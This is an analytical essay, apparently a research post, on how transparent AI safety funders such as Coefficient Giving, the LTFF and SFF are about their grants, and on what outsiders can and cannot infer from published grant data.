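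Journalism is unusually sensitive because a newspaper depends on its reputation for independence. A grant for reporting on AI companies would carry a similar risk, unlike a grant for research on sparse autoencoders. Campaign plans are even more sensitive, because an opponent could learn much more from a campaigner's strategy than from a funder's opinion of the campaigner. Open Philanthropy hosted Compassion in World Farming's *Our US strategy in summary* (2015) with the word "Confidential" still in its footer.

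### Frankness about people

The objections about harm and candour depend on who would read a rationale, and in AI safety the readers may include almost everyone who could employ or fund the recipient. MIRI survived Open Philanthropy's criticism and received a larger grant the next year, but it had reserves and public defenders. A researcher working alone might find it much harder to recover from being called disorganised in a public rationale.

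GiveWell let organisations withdraw from its review, sometimes after it had drafted a page about them, and then published only that they had declined to take part. This made applying safer, but it probably kept some of the least favourable assessments out of the public record. If recipients can block criticism, published rationales are likely to be more favourable than private ones.

In Bollard's experience, when Open Philanthropy published applications, recipients limited what they told it or had to write a second version for the public. Evaluators would probably be less candid too. An SFF recommender who expected applicants to read her notes might leave out her doubts about a founder's honesty, and Tallinn would then decide without knowing about them.

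Funders can write separate rationales for colleagues and the public, but this takes more time than publishing the internal document. They have to accept some loss of candour or some extra work, and the extra work is easier to justify for a $20 million grant than for a $20,000 one.

### The argument over one-paragraph writeups

Grilo asked in 2024 whether Open Philanthropy should write more than one paragraph about its large grants. A commenter called MathiasKB, whose reply got the most votes, regretted that so many valuable analyses stayed private. But he predicted that if the funder released them, somebody would find factual errors in one, others would call the work irresponsible and ask why the funder had not responded, and a later post would cite the episode as evidence that the leaders of effective altruism were incompetent. He thought the errors would be real, but that correcting all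 of them in advance would not be worth the effort. He wanted readers to offer more criticism with less judgement. He had seen some of the internal analyses and thought they were pretty good.

Habryka agreed, even though he often criticises organisations in effective altruism himself. He wanted people to be less "nitpicky", and said he had tried to set an example by publishing his own quite rough evaluations for the LTFF. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that he would like more criticism, as long as it did not misrepresent the funder. He worried about people quoting the funder in bad faith.

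The commenter cata thought MathiasKB had too little faith in the truth. GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets, critics find faults in them, and cata trusts its judgement more as a result. David T added that GiveWell had dropped whole programmes when new evidence showed that its original reasons were too optimistic, and people still respected it. But GiveWell's readers come for the analysis, so they may be more forgiving than people who hear about a single surprising grant.

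Funders have also faced unfair criticism when they published little or no explanation. David T pointed to Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that a charity bought as a conference venue with Open Philanthropy's money. People argued fiercely about it before the funder had published even a paragraph, when they knew little except the price. The LTFF's video game grant and the Good Ventures exits also drew long arguments, although neither came with a detailed rationale. To support the objection, MathiasKB would need to show that explained grants attract more unfair criticism than unexplained ones, and these cases suggest the difference may be small.

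Jason, another commenter, questioned the claim that the errors would not be worth fixing. He argued that a few errors large enough to change a decision would justify the effort, and that a mistake in a five-paragraph summary is more likely to matter than one in a thirty-page report. He also noted that Grilo had never asked for the full internal analyses. But publishing after a grant is made can help correct only a renewal or the next decision, so someone else in the thread proposed publishing small pieces of analysis before each decision. This would make criticism more useful but would also expose applicants who might be turned down.

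Linchuan Zhang defended the LTFF by pointing to the time it takes to write rationales. Grilo had calculated that Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people start them, published about 52 times as many words per dollar as EA Funds. Zhang replied that Charity Entrepreneurship wrote perhaps four to eight reports a year, while the LTFF alone made about 200 grants, and that word counts don't measure how much readers learn. He would have to write any extra rationales himself, and he asked his critics which of his other posts he should drop to make time. Grilo conceded that a few longer writeups might be enough for donors to judge the managers.

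### Partial remedies

| Remedy | Extra work for the funder | Objections it meets | Who still goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from applications | Little, if applicants agree in advance | Time, and harm from the funder's criticism | Anyone who wants the funder's own reasons |
| Delayed release | Some editing | Opponents, and part of the harm to recipients | Applicants and donors who need the reasons now |
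| Detailed writeups of a random sample | About a tenth of the full cost for a 10 per cent sample | Time | Anyone interested in a grant outside the sample |
| Anonymised borderline cases | Moderate, because someone has to disguise each case | Harm to recipients, and most of the concern about candour | Critics, who can't check the facts or the outcome |
| Confidential sharing with other funders | Little | Opponents, petty objections and some private evidence | Small donors, applicants and the public |

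Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, puts the first remedy into practice. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and grantmakers explain their decisions in comments of a few paragraphs. Austin Chen of Manifund estimated in Grilo's thread that a proposal contains about 70 per cent of the context a grantmaker has. He thought at least 80 per cent of applications in effective altruism would be suitable for posting. About two people ran the platform, which had moved some $3 million by April 2024.

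The comments are essential to this system. The missing 30 per cent probably includes references, comparisons with other applicants and private doubts, which often decide a grant. If a funder published only extracts from applications, readers would learn more about the project but hardly anything about why the funder chose it.

Manifund's experience and Bollard's may both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. People who apply through Manifund know that everyone can read their proposal, and those who want confidentiality can go to another funder. If Coefficient Giving made every application public, people with confidential plans would have few other places to ask for large sums. It could instead make publication optional, and technical researchers would have the least reason to refuse. Zhang said that EA Funds had started work on publishing some applications, though he made no promises.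 He guessed that rejected applications would be more useful than accepted ones.

#### Choosing grants at random

Jason suggested publishing detailed writeups for a random 10 per cent of grants, selected after the funding decisions were made. Grilo thought this would provide more than half the value of explaining every grant. The LTFF wrote longer entries for about 5 per cent of its grants in 2023 and 2024, but it chose interesting ones. Writing about the same number of randomly selected grants would have taken about as much time and given donors a better idea of a typical decision.

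Explaining a random sample of grants is much better for assessing managers than for catching a particular mistake. Suppose a fund makes 200 grants, ten of which involve an undisclosed friendship, and publishes rationales for 20 chosen at random. The sample has about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one grant involves such a friendship, the chance of including it falls to 10 per cent.

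Grilo wanted a grant's odds of selection to be proportional to its size. On Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures, a sample of 23 grants would then be certain to include any grant above roughly $17 million, such as FAR.AI's $28.7 million, while a $180,000 grant like Larchfield's would have about a 1 per cent chance. Jason worried that grantmakers would know which decisions the public was likely to see, and preferred odds somewhere between equal and proportional. That predictability seems acceptable for the largest grants, where extra care would be useful.

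#### Waiting, disguising and sharing in private

Karnofsky's 2016 policy of holding back sensitive grants set no date for releasing them. A fixed date would be more useful. If the funder wrote its rationale when it made the grant and released it unchanged two years later, opponents would usually learn of the plans too late to obstruct them, and readers could compare the original hopes with the results. The LTFF's late reports didn't allow this comparison when managers wrote them from memory. A delay helps less with campaigns that last many years, or with criticism of people who still work in the field.

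The LTFF's fictionalised near misses probably help applicants more than the other remedies do, but donors who want to hold managers to account still need real rationales.

Confidential sharing is the easiest option for a funder to accept. Karnofsky included it in his 2016 plans, and a reader of his 2017 essay described another foundation that shared its grant writeups this way. The foundation had sent the reader the writeups, "a treasure trove of useful information", but refused to let them appear online, for much the same reasons Karnofsky gave. It shared them only with a group of like-minded foundations. Such foundations can save each other work, but they are less likely than outsiders to question assumptions they all hold.

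The three funders would need different remedies. Coefficient Giving could publish edited versions of its internal writeups, immediately for its largest technical grants and after a delay for policy grants. The Transformative AI Fund could ask all applicants to agree that they might be selected for a detailed writeup, so that nobody would have to consent after a decision. SFF could invite its recommenders, who already write notes, to each release a few sentences about the largest amounts they directed.

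## What cannot be inferred from published grants

Until funders publish more of their reasons, most outsiders have to work from recipients, amounts and dates. They cannot tell from these alone whether a funder rejected the groups it does not list, whether it thinks most highly of the groups it gives most to, whether its totals reflect its priorities, or whether a recipient's success reflects the funder's good judgement.

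### Absence and rejection

A donor who can't find an organisation in a funder's database can't tell from this whether the funder rejected it or it never applied. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 100 organisations, 30 of them apply to this funder, and it accepts 20 per cent of applicants. Six organisations get a grant, 24 are rejected, and 70 never apply. The funder therefore rejected 24 of the 94 organisations missing from the database, or about 26 per cent.

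If *a* is the share of organisations that apply and *f* is the share of applicants that the funder accepts, then:

Chance that an unlisted organisation was rejected = *a*(1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *af*)

| Share of organisations that apply | Funder accepts 5% | Funder accepts 20% | Funder accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 30% | 29% | 26% | 18% |
| 60% | 59% | 55% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 88% | 82% |

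The chance that an organisation without a grant applied and was rejected depends much more on what share of organisations apply than on what share of applications the funder accepts. For example, when the LTFF's acceptance rate fell from 37.4 to 19.3 per cent, this chance would have risen only from 21 to 26 per cent if 30 per cent of organisations had applied. Funders sometimes publish acceptance rates, but nobody knows what share of possible applicants applied.

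Grants that a funder keeps private hardly change the result. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains that the database, which includes the LTFF's grants, covers only public ones. If two of the six grants in the example were private, the database would leave out 96 organisations, of which the funder would have rejected 25 per cent. The donor would learn more by asking Larchfield whether it applied than by searching further. If it did apply, only 26 organisations remain in the comparison, 24 of them rejected, and the chance of a rejection rises to 92 per cent.

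The calculation works for a fund with an application form, but less well for Coefficient Giving, which finds most of its recipients itself. A staff member may talk to a group once, write a short note and learn that senior colleagues aren't interested. The group never applied and may not know anyone considered it.

Some groups that the staff think highly of are also missing. For 2024, Open Philanthropy generally excluded from its database grants that it had advised for donors other than Good Ventures, to avoid taking undue credit. Coefficient Giving claims in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can typically offer such donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This claim is probably somewhat optimistic, since it comes from an appeal to new donors, but if it is even roughly right, the database omits some of the best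 projects the staff know of.

Even a confirmed rejection is weak evidence against a project. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

### Amount and esteem

Coefficient Giving asks recipients to announce its "support" or "funding", and gives "endorsed our mission" as an example of what not to write. The amount of a grant in its database doesn't necessarily indicate endorsement either.

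A grant can't sensibly be larger than the recipient can spend. During an investigation, Coefficient Giving's staff ask how a group would use grants of different sizes. A two-person theory group might have no use for $20 million, while an experimental lab could spend it on computing power.

Epoch AI's grants show how the recipient's plans and the length of a grant affect the amount. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records $4,132,488 over two years, all under February 2025. The renewal approved by 2026 was for $68 million over three years, about 11 times as much per year. Comparing only these two grants overstates the increase in support. Coefficient Giving described the $68 million as more than double its previous four years of support, which therefore came to less than $34 million, or $8.5 million a year, and must include other grants. Compared with that total, the annual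 amount rose at least 2.7 times. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so its plans explain most of the increase, rather than a higher opinion of Epoch.

The recipient may also refuse to depend on one donor. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Suppose Larchfield has grown and needs $1 million a year, but accepts no more than half of its income from Good Ventures. If other donors give $300,000, Good Ventures can give only $300,000, even if it would happily pay for everything. If they give $500,000, it can give $500,000. In general, if *s* is the largest share that the recipient will accept from one funder:

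Largest possible grant = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) × money from everyone else

If Good Ventures' share of a recipient's funding is limited to one half, each outside dollar allows another dollar from Good Ventures. If the limit is one third, each outside dollar allows only 50 cents. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, and it has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches too. SFF's matching pledges affect grant amounts similarly. In each case, the size of the grant partly reflects how well the recipient raises money from others.

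Readers can also mistake part of a grant for the whole. A news report put Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research at $36 million, while Coefficient Giving mentions more than $70 million over the next two years. The smaller figure may be one year's share of the larger one, or there may be two separate grants. Comparing Redwood's $36 million with Epoch's $68 million would probably put them in the wrong order for annual support.

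Readers can't tell from a grant's size how enthusiastic the funder was unless they also know the amount requested or the funder's reasons. Habryka recommended $70,000 for Metaculus, which had asked for $150,000, and he explained the difference. Open Philanthropy chose the amount of MIRI's $500,000 grant partly to signal its attitude, but readers know this only because it wrote a rationale.

### Totals and priorities

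Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, the most detailed outside estimate for that year, counted $28 million from the public grant list in October 2024, a sixth of that amount. The count included grants in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excluded policy grants and categorized the rest, mostly by name.

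Two other figures help explain the gap. The full-year projection implies multiplying the October figures by about 1.2, which would give roughly $34 million. Open Philanthropy separately reported committing about $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in 2024.

| Count for 2024 | What it covers | Amount | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's total | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | |
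| Open Philanthropy's review | Technical safety research projects | About $50 million | $118 million |
| Outside count, projected to December | Public grants in one focus area, without policy | About $34 million | $16 million |
| Outside count in October | The same grants, for about ten months | $28 million | $6 million |

Differences in scope probably account for most of the $140 million gap. Fieldbuilding, for instance, often belonged to another focus area. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2,381,609 for MATS under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so anyone who filtered for AI risk would have missed it. The $118 million is not a precise measure of security and fieldbuilding, because the two official figures were published more than a year apart and may use different definitions of research.

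The $16 million could include several things:

- **Publication delay.** Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* mentions a backlog that sometimes held up new pages, and recipients could ask for a delay. Some of the grants made before October were probably not yet online.
- **Other donors.** Donors besides Good Ventures supplied about 15 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. If that share applied to technical research, it would come to $7.5 million, nearly half of the $16 million.
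- **Unpublished grants.** The funder withheld a few grants and did not publish their total.
- **Sorting errors.** The author expected some, having classified most grants from their names alone.

The difference between commitments and payments explains little here, because both sides counted commitments. A multi-year grant appears in full under its award date, as Epoch's did. The difference matters more when someone compares Coefficient Giving's totals with a tax return or with what recipients spend. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Recipients won't spend most of that for months or years.

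In the outside count, evaluations and benchmarks received 68 per cent of the $28 million, or about $19 million. Scaled to a full year, that is about $23 million, close to the $25 million that Open Philanthropy reported spending on benchmarks for AI agents. The public list gave a good estimate of spending on this one programme, which had its own call for proposals and a recognisable kind of grant.

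For 2025, by contrast, the public total is larger than the official one. Coefficient Giving reported $351 million, but *AI safety funder bulletin* found about $400 million in the funder's public grants. The bulletin added up two whole funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, so it probably included work that the official total leaves out. At least $49 million of its count must fall outside Coefficient Giving's definition, and more if some grants within the definition were unpublished. Subtracting the public total from the official one would give a negative number for 2025, so this method can't show how much a funder keeps private.

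#### What low spending meant in 2024

Even a completely accurate total of a funder's grants would not show what the funder cares about. In the outside analysis, technical grants other than evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 per cent. That drop does not by itself show that Open Philanthropy had lost faith in such research.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in early 2025 that disappointing returns on past technical grants were one reason the funder had not expanded its spending sooner. He also blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, including a failed search for someone to lead the work. He thought in retrospect that the funder had spent too slowly and was now catching up. Both its judgement of the research and its staff shortage affected how much it spent, and only the funder could tell how much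 each mattered.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time still limits what it can fund, and its donors limit it too. Berger warned that as more of the money came from partners with their own preferences, the division between causes would increasingly stop reflecting his organisation's views. A small total for a field may mean that its staff have a low opinion of the field, that nobody has been hired to run it, or that no donor wants to fund it.

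#### How much of SFF's money goes to AI

The estimate that about 86 per cent of SFF's 2025 round went to AI depends on how its author classified the recipients. The author gave each organisation one or two causes, based on its work in the previous two years. Groups that worked mainly or only on AI received $28.2 million of the round's $34.2 million. Adding every group for which AI was one of two causes raised the total to $30.6 million. The estimate is the midpoint of these two totals, as a share of the round.

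| Way of counting | AI's share of the 2025 round |
|---|---|
| Only groups that work mainly on AI | 82% |
| Midpoint | 86% |
| Every group with AI among its causes | 89% |
| Midpoint, without the Fairness Track's $1.80 million | 81% |
| Midpoint, if no matching pledge is paid and all pledges were for AI | 80% |

The fourth and fifth rows are rough tests. The fourth assumes that the author counted all of the Fairness Track's money as AI, though many readers wouldn't call that track's work for disadvantaged people AI safety. The fifth removes the $9.71 million in matching pledges. AI dominates however one counts, but the figures are too uncertain to show that its share was 86 per cent rather than 80. *AI safety funder bulletin* in effect puts the share at 100 per cent, because it enters the whole round ($35 million and 89 grants) as AI safety money.

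Classification can also create a false trend. A quicker outside classification of SFF's 2024 round put about 71 per cent in AI, so the share appears to jump by 15 percentage points in 2025. But that classification left 24 smaller recipients, including MIRI, uncategorised, and counting them all as AI would raise the 2024 figure to 76 per cent. The share probably did rise, but by less than 15 points.

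### Success and good judgement

In its 2025 appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving says that developers and testers use Cybench, a benchmark it funded, to check new models for dangerous hacking abilities. It also says that BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people in its courses, and cites MATS's figure that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

A funder could compile a list of successful grants without choosing well. Suppose 1,000 groups apply, and 100 of them will do excellent work whether or not this funder supports them. A funder that picks 200 groups at random will include about 20 of the 100, which is plenty for an annual review. A funder with very good judgement might include 60 among its 200. Readers who see only each funder's ten best examples can't tell the two apart. They would need to know how many of the excellent groups each funder rejected.

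The example also shows that choosing good groups and giving money where it makes a difference are separate abilities, though a success can seem to prove both. The skilled funder chose better groups than those drawn from the hat, but its money achieved nothing, because those groups would have done the same work anyway. Another funder might pick mediocre applicants whom the money helps a great deal. MATS's figure raises both problems. If 60 per cent of the applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected also ended up in the field, the programme would have added at most about 20 percentage points for people like them. Coefficient Giving's share of the credit would then depend on whether MATS could have found the money elsewhere. SFF, for example, recommended $639,000 for MATS in 2024.

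#### Comparisons with narrowly rejected applicants

Economists have studied the effect of science grants by comparing applicants close to the funding cut-off. If an agency funds proposals that reviewers score above a certain level, those just above and just below it should be almost equally good. Later differences between the two groups then come mostly from the grant.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied this method to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggested that unsuccessful applicants often found other funding. A researcher could therefore publish excellent work with an NIH grant even though the grant made little difference to what they published.

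Other comparisons near a cut-off have found larger effects on careers. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, examined a Dutch programme for early-career researchers. Narrow winners received more than twice as much research money over the following eight years as applicants who had just missed out, partly because some of the latter stopped applying for grants. An AI safety funder that cites a former grantee's later funding as proof of a good choice may be seeing the same effect, since the first grant can help attract the next.

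Narrowly missing a grant does not always hurt a researcher's later work, however. In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang studied junior NIH applicants. Those who just missed a grant were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners. Wang, Jones and Wang argued that the departure of weaker researchers did not fully explain the difference.

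#### What AI safety funders would have to release

Nobody could run such a study from the funders' public records. A researcher would need:

- all applications close to the funding bar, including the rejected ones
- each application's score or rank before the final decision, and where the bar was at the time
- the decision, with any exceptions to the ranking
- other money the applicant received for the same work
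- later results, collected in the same way for both groups

The LTFF is the most suitable funder to study because its managers voted on many applications, although its bar for funding changed several times. SFF has numerical valuations but no single cut-off, because the amount given depends on whose turn it is to allocate money and what others have already funded. Coefficient Giving finds most recipients itself and may revise a proposal with them before approving it, so a study of its grants would have to focus on its open calls.

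The LTFF made 825 decisions in 11 months of 2023 and 2024. If a tenth of the applications were close to the bar, split evenly, about 41 would have been narrowly funded and 41 narrowly rejected. At that rate, detecting a rise in major successes from 5 to 10 per cent would take about ten years of applications, because rare outcomes require large samples. A difference in a more common outcome would be easier to detect. If 70 per cent of the narrowly funded applicants still worked in AI safety two years later, compared with half of the narrowly rejected ones, about 93 in each group would be enough, which would take just over two years of applications.

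Even from this study, a researcher could learn little about a fund's best grants, which may have scored so far above the bar that no similar applicants were rejected. If borderline grants made no difference, the fund should probably have raised its bar, but it might still have chosen its best projects well. To test that, a researcher would also need scores for the easy decisions, to check whether the highest-rated grants did better than the rest.

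A study doesn't need to name rejected applicants, who never agreed to publicity. A funder could give its records to an outside researcher in confidence and let the researcher publish only totals, much as Sempere did with the LTFF's early grants. A funder that can't rank the applications near its funding bar could also choose among them at random. This would make it easier to compare funded and rejected applicants, because only chance would decide which of them received money.

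### What outsiders can work out

Readers can still draw some conclusions despite these gaps, especially when the differences are large. FAR.AI received $28.7 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and SFF recommended $919,000 for it the same year. An outsider can tell that FAR.AI depends more on Coefficient Giving without knowing how long the larger grant lasts. Even if it covered five years, it would provide more than six times as much a year as SFF's whole recommendation. To work out the grant's share of FAR.AI's budget, a reader still needs FAR.AI's total income, which is usually in a tax return.

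Published figures give only a rough measure of how much the field depends on its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders, and many of the amounts are only its best guesses. By its figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the funders' combined giving in 2025 and about 56 per cent in 2026. The share falls, even though Coefficient Giving's own giving is due to grow by two and a half times, because the bulletin estimates that Longview Philanthropy will move about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation about $250 million. The Longview estimate is double the rise in a total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. Either estimate could be badly wrong. But the 2025 figures for the other funders would have to be far too low for Coefficient Giving not to have been the main source of money that year.

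Comparing one funder's totals across years is more reliable than comparing totals between funders, provided the definition stays the same. Coefficient Giving described its work the same way for the $168 million in 2024, the $351 million in 2025 and the $1 billion expected in 2026. Readers may not know exactly which grants each total includes, but they can be fairly confident that the total more than doubled in 2025.

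The latest year in a public series is usually incomplete, so it needs more caution. *Historical EA Funding Data* (2025) reported a steady decline in effective altruist grantmaking since 2022, then revised some conclusions after adding more data. When *EA Grants Database* introduced a searchable collection of grants, a reader noticed that it contained nothing from Coefficient Giving since September, although the funder's own pages listed newer grants. The problem was soon fixed, but until then users could have mistaken the missing grants for a halt in funding.

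Public listings also show when funders support the same groups or each other, which matters when adding up totals. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF plan to put about $17 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting that money under each donor and again when Lightcone Commons distributes it would overstate total giving by about $17 million. This is about 1 per cent of the bulletin's forecast for giving in 2026, but most of its forecast for giving from Lightcone Commons.

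Grants from two funders to the same recipient do not show that two separate groups of people looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusion. MIRI, FAR.AI and Lightcone have all had money from more than one of these funders, which a donor may find reassuring. But the LTFF's former chair worked for Open Philanthropy, and the funders often consult the same small circle of researchers.
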